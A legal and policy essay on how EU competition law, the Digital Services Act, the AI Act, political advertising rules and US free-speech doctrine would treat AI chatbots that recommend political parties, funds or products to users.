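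The Commission did not have to define a market or show that anyone had suffered harm. *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* (Southern, 2026) reports that in early September Google introduced redesigned results for hotel, flight, transport and product searches across the European Economic Area. *Google Says EU DMA Changes Resulted In Largest Reduction In Search Quality* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google called the changes the largest reduction in quality in the history of its search engine. Google has an interest in making that claim, but even if it is right, the new page could comply with the law, because the test is whether Google favours its own services over its rivals', not how well the page serves users.

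The Commission said in July that Google's tests for hotels, flights and shopping were substantial progress, and that it was still assessing the changes to shopping ads and sport. Industry groups said the same day, in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), that it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice. The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its links, or AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The Commission is discussing Google's proposals for both. The Initiative for Neutral Search wants the ban to cover both products, according to Tech Policy Press.

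The July reasoning could fit a voting question well. Suppose a Dutch voter asks AI Mode which party suits her, and it names one, with a link to StemWijzer far below. StemWijzer performs much the same task, and the Commission judges similarity by tasks and functions, not by whether users would switch between services. It is harder to decide whether the answer is a distinct service or just search output in sentences. An answer that draws on pages from across the open web looks like search output, but this is less clear when the answer comes mainly from the model's training. If the Commission decided that AI Mode was a distinct service, Google might have to give StemWijzer comparable prominence, so the voter would see a tool with a published method beside the AI's answer. If she didn't, only StemWijzer's makers could complain.

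### Google's search data for chatbots

A week before the fine, the Commission used Article 6(11) of the act to help chatbots compete with Google. The article requires Google to share anonymised data about what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google had proposed removing 90 to 100% of unique queries from the data and had excluded chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

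Under the decision of 16 July 2026, a chatbot that searches the web can qualify for the data. Its provider must have offered search in the EU for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users there and must pass an independent audit. The provider may use the data to find better pages for its chatbot's answers, but not to train a general-purpose AI model or to copy Google's results systematically. The decision gives Google until January 2027 to finalise its prices, which must reflect the cost of sharing.

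Google appealed in September, arguing that the order would force it to hand over private searches without adequate anonymisation (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). The case is before the EU General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*).

The data might help a chatbot find the website of a party that it now overlooks. But Google must delete very long queries and those with rare terms to protect privacy, and a voter who writes out three policy wishes has probably typed a long query. The decision also does not require chatbots to treat websites fairly. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, 2026).

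### Germany's protection for journalism

Germany has come closer than the EU to a duty of equal treatment. The State Media Treaty between its sixteen states, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries" such as search engines and social networks with at least a million monthly users in the country. They must publish the central criteria by which they select and present content. Those with a particularly strong influence on the visibility of journalistic content must also not discriminate against it.

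The treaty largely avoids Grimmelmann's problem. Under the treaty, an intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its own published criteria without an objective reason. A regulator can check this without deciding which newspaper should rank first. But an intermediary also discriminates if its criteria unfairly and systematically hinder some publishers, and to judge that, the regulator again needs a view of which criteria are fair.

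A dispute about health information shows that such rules benefit competing publishers. In 2020 Google agreed with the federal health ministry to show articles from the ministry's health portal in prominent boxes when people searched for illnesses. NetDoktor, a private health site, sued. A Munich court stopped the arrangement in February 2021 under competition law, and the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened a case under the treaty. The ministry's articles might have served the patient choosing between surgery and radiotherapy well, but the case did not depend on their medical accuracy.

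The treaty's purpose is diversity of opinion, so it is closer to the voter's interests than competition law is. Normally, though, only a publisher of journalistic content can start a case, and the authorities act on their own only when a breach is obvious. It is also uncertain whether the treaty covers chatbots, because it describes services that select and present other people's journalism, whereas a chatbot usually rewrites it. If the treaty did apply, it could work against the voter's interests. A party newspaper such as Japan's *Akahata* might count as journalism, and it could then complain about a provider that marked it down to make voting advice more balanced.

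### Japan's smartphone law and the Tabelog case

Japan's Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software took full effect on 18 December 2025. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and binds the companies that the Japan Fair Trade Commission designates. For search, the commission has designated Google. Unless it has a justifiable reason, Google must not favour its own goods and services over competing ones in search results. The European rule does not expressly offer a justifiable-reason defence. A separate chatbot app would come under the Japanese provision only if it counted as a search engine and its provider were large enough to be designated.

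Japanese courts have also considered a ranking change by a company that had no product of its own in the list. Tabelog, a popular restaurant-review site, gives each restaurant a score calculated from users' ratings. In 2019 its operator, Kakaku.com, changed the algorithm, which lowered the scores of many chain restaurants. Hanryumura, a Korean barbecue chain, sued, saying it had lost customers as a result.

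In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court awarded the chain ¥38.4 million. It held that Kakaku.com had abused a superior bargaining position, which Japanese competition law prohibits to protect businesses that depend on a stronger partner. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in January 2024 because it found that Kakaku.com had reasonable grounds for the change, even though it had harmed the chain.

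Suppose a provider decided that its chatbot recommended tiny political parties too often and adjusted it. On the High Court's approach, a judge would ask whether the provider had a sensible reason, not how often the chatbot ought to recommend each party. Parties would also struggle to use this doctrine because they don't do business with the provider, as restaurants do with Tabelog.

### Why the United States has no neutrality duty

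The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, investigated Google over search bias at about the same time as the European Commission. *Proposed Remedies for Search Bias* (Ammori and Pelican, 2012) reviewed the remedies critics wanted, including neutrality rules, more transparency and a ban on exclusive agreements. In January 2013 the FTC's five commissioners unanimously closed the search-bias part of the inquiry. They concluded that Google had changed its results page mainly to improve it for users, and that the damage to some rivals was a normal result of competition.

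The FTC and the European Commission had examined much the same conduct. The FTC asked whether the design plausibly benefited users and, once it accepted that it did, gave little weight to rivals' losses. The Commission gave more weight to Google's exempting itself from demotions it applied to rivals. An American court would probably be as lenient towards a chatbot that recommended its provider's own products, if the provider could show that users liked the result.

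The remedies in *United States v. Google* do not regulate how Google ranks websites. In August 2023 a federal court in Washington dismissed the states' claim that Google harmed specialised search sites by the way it displayed results. A year later the court held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In September 2025 it barred exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, who may include AI companies. It declined to make Google sell Chrome, and both sides appealed.

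American antitrust law rarely requires even a monopolist to help its rivals, so a neutrality duty would need a new statute. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill against self-preferencing, passed a Senate committee in 2022 but never reached a full Senate vote. Any such statute would also face a constitutional objection, because several American courts have treated search results as speech.

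### The voter's question under a neutrality rule

The claimants in all these cases were businesses, from Foundem to the barbecue chain. Party B could also complain under a duty of equal treatment, but its complaint would not be very convincing if its own website had blocked the chatbot's search software. The voter has no claim under any of these laws.

The duties also depend on there being a list. PPC Land reports that Google could comply with the July decision by giving rivals the same prominence as its own services or by removing the extra prominence altogether. A chatbot that names only Party A would have to show several parties to treat them equally, which would give the voter a ranking instead of a recommendation. That might well be better for a voter whose two closest parties are nearly tied. But a law that required this would in effect ban single-party answers, and lawmakers should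 debate that ban openly instead of deriving it from a rule about search results.

Neutrality also does not determine which party is right for a voter. Grok sent nearly every voter who mentioned only Article 9 to the Communists. If the party's open website was the cause, the software applied one rule to everyone and still produced lopsided advice. Consistent criteria do not settle how much a voter's wish for lower taxes should count against her wish for childcare. Grimmelmann's objection to search neutrality is even stronger here, because a search user who dislikes the first result can try the next one.

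### Detecting self-preferencing in a single answer

These objections do not defeat the narrowest version of search neutrality. An investigator can detect self-preferencing and hidden payment without knowing which option is best, even when an answer names only one. Suppose the man of fifty asks where to put his pension savings, and the chatbot names a fund run by a sister company of its provider. The investigator can identify the conflict of interest from that answer and a company register. If an outside fund has paid for the recommendation, the payment will be in the provider's accounts.

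To show that the interest changed the answer, the investigator has to ask the same question many times. Suppose a chatbot named a particular fund in 60 of 500 answers before its provider bought the fund, and in 150 of 500 afterwards. The share rose from 12% to 30%, and chance alone would seldom move it by more than about five points. The provider may say that it had also updated its model. The investigator can then give the chatbot the fund's fees and past returns under an invented name. If the chatbot recommends the fund only under its real name, the fund's merits don't explain the preference.

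The rule against hidden payment already covers search. FTC staff told search engines in 2002 to distinguish paid results clearly from others, and repeated the advice in 2013. A 2019 EU directive made undisclosed payment for a higher ranking a commercial practice that is always unfair. Neither measure depends on how many results a page shows, so regulators could apply the same principle to a chatbot that names a single fund or pair of running shoes.

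The voter would gain less from this duty. Providers do not normally own political parties, and a party that bought a recommendation would probably come under election law rather than the directive, which protects consumers buying goods and services. An investigator could still use the invented-name test to check whether a chatbot favours Party A for its name rather than its policies. But in the tests in Japan, the Netherlands and Hungary, nobody found a payment or a shared owner behind the favoured parties, so a ban on self-preferencing and hidden payment would not have changed those answers.

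## How EU law classifies ChatGPT and voting advice

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. This requires OpenAI to identify and reduce any harm ChatGPT may do to society, including to elections, but the designation is not meant to make ChatGPT neutral. Voting advice could also fall under the AI Act, which puts strict duties on AI systems intended to influence votes, and under a 2024 regulation on political advertising.

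### The definition and the numbers

Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as a type of intermediary service, meaning one that transmits or stores other people's information. It must let people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and return results "in any format" that lets them find information related to their request. The Commission can designate a search engine as very large once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

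OpenAI counts only the people who use ChatGPT's search features, but that number has long exceeded the threshold. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, reported an average of 120.4 million monthly users. The designation was based on an average of 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The latest figure in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* is 185.6 million, for the six months to September.

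That left the question of whether ChatGPT is a search engine. The European Commission gave its public reasoning in two sentences. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, it wrote that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The act has no category called "hybrid service". Three days after the announcement, the media lawyer Tobias Mast pointed out in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026) that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself.

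### Classifying a service by what it does

Lawyers who favoured the designation argued that classification should depend on what a service does for its users, not on how it is built. Someone can ask Google or ChatGPT when the polls close, and in both cases software searches websites and returns the answer. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, find support for this argument in the words "in any format" and in a recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. The recital treats a chatbot as a possible search engine if it searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single output.

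They also answer the objection that many websites block ChatGPT's software. Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages and is still considered a search engine, so the act's phrase "in principle, all websites" must allow for gaps. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites as a precedent the Commission's decision to fine the social network X €120 million in December 2025, which took a "functional approach" to another of the act's terms, "provider".

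The objection is that a service that writes answers does not return results. According to Inside Telecom's *Europe’s Digital Dilemma and the Long Road to Regulating ChatGPT*, Joan Barata, a visiting professor at Católica University in Porto, wanted the law to distinguish tools that only assist with searching from tools that deliver "elaborated answers". Mast thinks the designation is reasonable but says some of the act's provisions fit chatbots badly, because lawmakers designed it for services that distribute other people's content and chatbots also create their own.

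This is a weak argument against the designation. Google also puts AI-written summaries above its links, and it is still a search engine. The objection is stronger on liability. The act shields hosting companies from liability for users' illegal content until they learn of it, on the theory that they did not write it. But if ChatGPT invents a corruption scandal about Party B, the claim did not come from a website. Lorente and Gardhouse themselves accept that a model's outputs are not hosted content, and base their case on the prompts that users store with OpenAI. A court could therefore accept that ChatGPT is a search engine and still hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT writes.

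### Answers without a web search

ChatGPT uses search for about 46% of queries, according to a 2025 estimate that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. It usually decides automatically whether to search, so a voter may get an answer based on current party websites or one based only on the model's training. The law may treat these two kinds of answer differently.

Lorente and Gardhouse would cover both. They argue that training compresses much of the web into the model, which then serves the same purpose as an index, the catalogue of pages that a search engine consults. This stretches the definition too far. A model that answers from training does not search websites, and under the act, only people who see information that a search engine has indexed count as its users. If meeting a request for information were enough, an online encyclopaedia would also be a search engine.

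In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) offer a better route to covering the chat function. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they argue that chat could be a related system of search. The Commission has left room for this reading by saying that it gains powers to investigate "where applicable, any related system". But it could also limit itself to search, just as it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. A cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, MLex reports.

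The answer matters for voting advice. When Miyazaki and Hall tested GPT-5.4 on Japanese voters, it leaned towards the Communists about as strongly without web search as with it. An assessment limited to answers that used search would miss the lean in the other answers, and OpenAI could move a voting question out of the assessment's scope by having ChatGPT answer without searching.

The rules also depend on which chatbot the voter uses. ChatGPT is the first that the Commission has designated in its own right. In October 2025 the Commission said that AI models could come under the act if a company built them into a service it had already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. That would cover Grok inside X and the AI summaries in Google Search. These extra duties don't apply to a separate chatbot app whose search feature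 has fewer than 45 million users in the EU, even if its advice is worse.

### What OpenAI must do, and when

According to the European Commission's page, OpenAI has four months from notification to meet its new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land's news report *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) said the duties would start at the end of December, which is consistent with that deadline. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which would allow only three months.

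OpenAI's main duty will be to assess "systemic risks", meaning harm that a service may do across a whole society. It must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The act lists illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public security, health and minors. Fundamental rights include media pluralism, meaning the public's access to a variety of independent news sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. In Japan, that would have meant asking why a party's newspaper appeared so often among them.

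OpenAI must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds, such as changing its algorithms or its interface. In March 2024 the Commission published guidelines on how very large services should protect elections. For generative AI, it recommended drawing on reliable sources for election information, warning users about possible errors and pointing them to official sources. A company may choose other measures if it can show that they work as well. Two months later the Commission used the act to demand information from Microsoft about Copilot, the chatbot in its search engine Bing, because it suspected that invented answers and deepfakes could mislead voters.

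Other duties let outsiders check the company's work. Independent auditors must examine its compliance every year, at its expense. Designated services must also publish a searchable repository of their advertisements and who paid for them. This matters more for ChatGPT because OpenAI announced advertising across Europe a few weeks before the designation. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) also lists an option to get recommendations that are not based on profiling. If this covers ChatGPT's answers, a voter could ask for an answer that ignores what the service has stored about her.

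Access for researchers may help most with voting advice. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. With OpenAI's data, researchers could count how often real users ask for voting advice and which parties they hear about, rather than only testing with invented voters. They would have to protect those users' privacy, because the conversations reveal political opinions, which get special protection under EU data protection law. The act also gives unvetted researchers access to data that is public on a service's interface, but this will help less with a chatbot, since only the user sees the answer.

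The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Searching for Answers* puts the usual length of an investigation at 18 to 24 months, so a case opened during a campaign would end long after the vote. The first companies the Commission designated submitted their risk assessments in August 2023, but the public could not read them until November 2024. At that pace, voters would see OpenAI's first assessment in spring 2028.

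### No duty to be neutral

These duties do not prescribe ChatGPT's answers. The Digital Markets Act forbids Google to favour its own services in search results, but the Digital Services Act contains no such ban and does not require equal treatment of political parties. OpenAI could respond to the risk to elections by having ChatGPT decline voting questions, show the three closest parties with reasons, or link to a voting advice application. It could also let ChatGPT keep naming one party if it had good evidence that the advice was sound.

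The act also sets no threshold at which a tilt becomes a systemic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the concentration on two parties in the Dutch tests harms an election or merely serves some voters badly. OpenAI makes the first judgment, and the auditors and the Commission review it. This approach is deliberately much more cautious than a neutrality rule, because a regulator that prescribed how often each party should appear in a chatbot's answers would be taking part in the election.

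The duties still give OpenAI a reason to look for harm, because they apply even when nobody intended it, as was probably the case in Japan. OpenAI would have to run tests like Miyazaki and Hall's itself or explain to its auditors why it had not.

*Searching for Answers* cites estimates that this approach costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of a technology industry association. Even the higher figure is under 1% of OpenAI's current revenue, but it would be a heavy burden for a smaller company approaching 45 million users.

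### The AI Act's test of purpose

The AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 8(b) covers AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Point 8(b) leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's canvassing routes.

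The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, keep logs, allow for human oversight, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and register the system in an EU database. These duties go further than those of the Digital Services Act because they concern the quality of the system itself and apply however many users it has. A voting chatbot that overlooked half the parties would struggle to meet the accuracy requirement.

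Whether point 8(b) covers ChatGPT depends on the word "intended". The act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems follow this definition, so a system is classified by the purpose its provider gives it, not by every use customers find for it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, and its 2024 instruction not to recommend candidates also suggests that voting advice is not an intended purpose. On this reading, ChatGPT probably falls outside point 8(b), even when it names a party.

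The Dutch data protection authority takes the opposite view, that chatbots giving voting advice can belong in the high-risk category. This is understandable because providers know that people ask for this advice and train their chatbots how to respond, and naming Party A may influence a vote regardless of the terms of use. The Commission's reading also lets a provider affect how its chatbot is classified by how it writes its documentation.

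The text of the act still supports the Commission's reading. Annex III also covers systems that screen job applicants or mark students' work, and people use general chatbots for both. If use alone made a system high-risk, every general chatbot would fall into several high-risk categories, and the word "intended" would have no effect. The Dutch reading would be stronger against a provider that advertised its chatbot as a voting aid or built a mode for elections.

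Companies that build on someone else's model are easier to classify. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general AI system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The makers of the AI-generated voting aids that appeared before the Dutch municipal elections of 2026 would be in this position. They might claim an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but it never applies to systems that profile people, and working out someone's best party from her opinions looks very much like profiling. StemWijzer probably isn't an AI system under the act, because it applies a formula that people wrote, so the duties would fall on the tools whose workings are hardest to check.

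None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to bring in the high-risk duties on 2 August 2026 but postponed those for Annex III to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

### When a recommendation is a political advertisement

The EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages that someone prepares, places or spreads by any means, normally for payment or as part of a campaign, so a sentence in a chatbot's answer can be an advertisement just as a poster can. The message must either come from a political actor, such as a party or candidate, or someone acting for one, or be liable to influence voting and designed to do so. Opinions published under editorial responsibility are exempt unless somebody has paid for them.

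If Party A paid OpenAI to have ChatGPT recommend it, the answer would need a label identifying it as political advertising and naming the sponsor and the election it relates to. A notice would have to give further details, including the amount paid. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for such advertising.

The rules on targeting would probably prevent the deal. A company may use personal data to target a political advertisement online only if it collected the data from the person targeted and she explicitly consented to this use. Even with her consent, it may not profile her using sensitive data, which includes political opinions. A chatbot that showed her an advertisement for Party A because she had just asked for tighter immigration rules would be profiling her in this way. A sponsored answer would be lawful only if it ignored her views, so it could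 hardly answer her question.

Google and Meta stopped taking political ads in the EU before the regulation on political advertising took full effect, because they thought it too difficult to comply with. Parties can still pay marketing firms to rewrite their websites so that chatbots quote them more often. The regulation may treat such a firm as a supplier of political advertising services, but the chatbot's provider receives no money and may not know about the firm's work, so the voter would see no label.

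### The voter under all three laws

Suppose the voter lives in Finland, which elects its parliament in April 2027. She tells ChatGPT her three wishes. It searches the web and names Party A, although Party B fits her wishes better.

The Digital Services Act applies because ChatGPT searched the web. By then OpenAI should have assessed whether its voting answers could harm an election and, if it found a serious risk, acted on it. If it did neither, the Commission can investigate. The voter can complain to the Finnish regulator, which can pass the complaint to the Irish regulator, but she can't demand a better answer. The act lets users claim compensation for loss or damage caused by a breach, but she would have trouble identifying any. If ChatGPT had answered from its training, the act would help her only if the Commission treated the chat function as a system related to its search service.

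The AI Act will not help the voter in this election, because its high-risk duties begin almost eight months afterwards. At the next election, in 2031, the authorities would look at how OpenAI describes ChatGPT. If OpenAI still describes it as a general assistant, it falls outside point 8(b) under the Commission's draft interpretation. If the voter uses a start-up's "find your party" app that runs on OpenAI's model, the start-up has to meet the high-risk duties, including the accuracy requirement.

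The political advertising regulation applies only if someone paid for the answer or designed it to influence her vote. If ChatGPT picked Party A because the party's website was easier to read, the answer is a mistake, not an advertisement. If Party A paid for the mention, the answer needed a label and may have been illegal even with one. The hardest case is if nobody paid, but OpenAI's managers preferred Party A and instructed ChatGPT to favour it. That answer is designed to influence her vote, which suggests advertising, but OpenAI could argue that it was expressing a political opinion under its own editorial responsibility, as a newspaper does when it endorses a party.

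## Editorial speech: a right to choose what to say

If the law treated chatbot providers like newspapers, OpenAI could instruct ChatGPT to recommend Party A to every voter, and a government that tried to stop it would probably lose in an American court. The provider would rely on editorial discretion, a publisher's freedom to decide what to include, leave out and emphasise. American judges first protected this freedom for newspapers, and some have since extended that protection to search engines and social media.

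### From newspapers to news feeds

In 1972 Pat Tornillo, the leader of a teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature, and the *Miami Herald* published editorials against him. A Florida law required newspapers to print a free reply from any candidate they attacked. The *Herald* refused to print Tornillo's, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. The justices reasoned that replies cost newspapers money and take up space, so editors might avoid controversy. They added that the law would be unconstitutional even if replies cost newspapers nothing, because the treatment of public issues and officials, "whether fair or unfair", is for editors to decide.

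Tornillo's side argued that few newspapers were left and that ordinary people had no means of answering them. The justices took this seriously but rejected government enforcement as the remedy. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a responsible press was desirable, but "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated". A proposal to regulate chatbots because a few companies run the most popular ones would face the same objection.

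An early case about search engines involved Search King, a company that sold advertising on websites at prices based on PageRank, the score Google gave each page. In 2002 Google cut Search King's own score from 8 to 4, and Search King sued for its lost business. A federal judge in Oklahoma dismissed the case in 2003 because the score was Google's opinion of a website's importance, and nobody can prove such an opinion false.

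In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), pro-democracy campaigners in New York accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their websites from American users at the Chinese government's request. The judge compared Baidu to an editor deciding which stories to run and dismissed the suit, relying on *Tornillo*. Whitney (2018), in *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy*, points out that the judge ignored the Chinese government's alleged role. Google won a similar case after it removed 231 websites connected with e-ventures, a firm that helps clients rise in search results. The judge held that the First Amendment protected the removal, whether "fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism". The losing plaintiffs in these cases had little money and some had no lawyer, so judges were under little pressure to question the comparison with newspapers.

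In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook makes expressive choices when it applies its own written standards to decide which posts appear in its News Feed, and that a state may not change that selection to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinions. Three justices regarded this part of her opinion as non-binding, and she did not decide whether the same applies to a feed that simply gives users more of what they already like.

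Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Kagan but asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out which posts are hateful. The question did not affect the outcome in *Moody*, but it matters a great deal for chatbots, because a language model composes the whole answer.

The argument for protecting chatbots has three premises: composing an answer involves expressive choices, the provider makes those choices, and the state may not override them.

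### Composing an answer involves expressive choices

When the voter asks an AI to recommend a party, it names one and gives some reasons but omits others. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that this is speech, not conduct, and that otherwise the government would decide which answers AI may give.

In a paper Google paid for, the law professor Eugene Volokh and the lawyer Donald Falk compared search engines with newspapers because both decide what to present and in what order. Whitney objects that this isn't enough to justify protection, since a grocery store does the same when it puts the pharmacy at the back and the sweets near the till, and nobody would protect its layout like an editorial. Whitney and the philosopher Robert Mark Simpson later argued that the protection of search results should depend on the reasons for protecting speech, not on how closely the results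 resemble something else, such as a newspaper.

Her objection is much weaker when applied to a chatbot. Bracha and Pasquale, who wanted a regulator for search engines, distinguished expression that an audience can agree or disagree with from expression that only performs a function, and put search rankings in the second group. Whitney thinks they were mostly right about how people see rankings. But a voter can dispute every sentence of a chatbot's paragraph explaining why Party A suits her, and many users do argue with chatbots.

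Another objection is that the sentences express nobody's thoughts. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described language models as stitching words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. That description fits the newest models poorly. Navaroli also cites a legal version of the objection that doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Two Stanford law graduates proposed that words count as speech only if the speaker knew what he was saying when he said it. ChatGPT's answer to the voter would fail that test, because nobody at OpenAI knows what it will say.

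A newspaper's owner hasn't read every article before it goes to print either, and the newspaper still has its speech rights. But the reporter knew what the article said, so the comparison only partly answers the objection. A better reply is that OpenAI's staff may know the general message even if they don't know the exact words, as they would if they had instructed ChatGPT to recommend Party A.

### The choices are the provider's

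The best-known American ruling on this point came in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose service lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its characters as it does those in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She relied on Barrett's concurrence and thought the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

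Garcia's lawyers had argued that speech requires a human being who intends to communicate something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes the precedent they used, in which the owners of a talking cat named Blackie claimed free speech rights on his behalf. The judges answered that a cat is not a person and that, in any event, "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". The comparison is weak because Character Technologies was claiming rights for itself and its users, not for the chatbot.

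Free speech groups thought the order was a serious mistake. The EFF, a digital rights group, argued that it is easy to overlook the human choices behind a chatbot's words, and that without protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged an early appeal, arguing that the answer would affect everyone who uses AI to communicate or find information. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also called the ruling wrong. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled. Conway had declined to decide the question early in the case and had not held that AI output is not speech, so the order is a weak precedent for either side.

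Garcia's side could also draw on providers' own statements. Whitney collected examples of technology companies that argued in court that their results were editorial speech but denied it elsewhere. Google said on a help page that its search predictions are not statements "by other people or Google", and a Google executive told a Senate committee in 2017, "We're not a newspaper." OpenAI has likewise warned in its terms of use that output may not represent the company's views. Such disclaimers weaken a company's claim in court that a law restricting its answers suppresses its opinion.

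Providers can reply that they choose the policy, even if they don't choose the sentences. Japan's Supreme Court accepted this argument for search engines in January 2017. A man whom police had arrested for paying a minor for sex wanted Google to remove reports of the arrest from searches for his name. The court observed that software produces search results automatically, but the operator designs it to follow the operator's own policy on what results to give, so supplying results is partly the operator's own expression. The court added that search engines help the public publish and find information. It held that Google had to remove a result only if the man's interest in privacy clearly outweighed the interest in keeping it, and ruled against him.

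The same reasoning would cover some of a chatbot's answers much better than others. If Anthropic trains Claude to give political viewpoints equal depth, Claude carries out a written policy when it answers even-handedly, much as Facebook's staff and software carry out its written standards. Grok's advice in Japan to vote for the Communists is different, because probably nobody at xAI wanted it or knew about it.

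The protection would therefore be strongest for deliberate political steering, which the public has most reason to worry about. A provider that deliberately favours Party A can point to a human decision, while one whose chatbot favours a party by accident has no message to defend. A law requiring providers to look for accidental bias would therefore face a weaker First Amendment challenge than a law against deliberate steering.

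### The state may not override them

Lawyers who compare chatbots with newspapers usually conclude that the government can't require a chatbot to give a different answer. Whitney responds with a 2006 Supreme Court case about law schools that barred military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The Court upheld a law that threatened to cut the funding of schools that treated military recruiters worse than other recruiters. The justices did not think a school speaks when it hosts a recruiter, since even high school students can tell a school's own views from those it must allow. Whitney suggests the same is true of a search engine forced to include a website, especially if it has already told users that the results aren't its opinion.

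The law school case would support a duty to put a link to a voting advice application beneath the chatbot's answer, but not a duty to change the answer. If a state required chatbots to name at least three parties with reasons for each, the provider would have to produce arguments for parties it had not wanted to recommend. That is closer to Florida's reply law than to providing a room at a job fair. *Moody* would also count against the requirement if the state's purpose was political balance.

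*Tornillo* doesn't protect newspapers from every law. They must pay taxes and obey competition and employment law, and they can be guilty of fraud. Judges have also allowed more regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers, as in *Red Lion* (1969), and of licensed professionals who advise clients. An AI provider could thus win the argument about editorial discretion and still face rules that don't require balance, such as a ban on knowingly stating a false polling date.

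### Listeners' rights

Listeners' rights could protect an AI's answer even if it has no human author. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices relied on the rights of the American who wanted to read the mail, so it didn't matter whether the foreign sender had any.

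Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this case for chatbots in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She warned that without protection a government could order that chatbots "only output things that recognize two genders". She compared the lawsuits with the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children. Whitney reads that opinion as resting on the rights of the games' creators and of the children who wanted to buy them, not on any right of the shops.

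Conway accepted part of this argument. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", but she declined to hold that the output was speech. If it isn't speech, it is hard to see what the First Amendment entitles users to receive, and her quotation marks suggest that she saw this difficulty.

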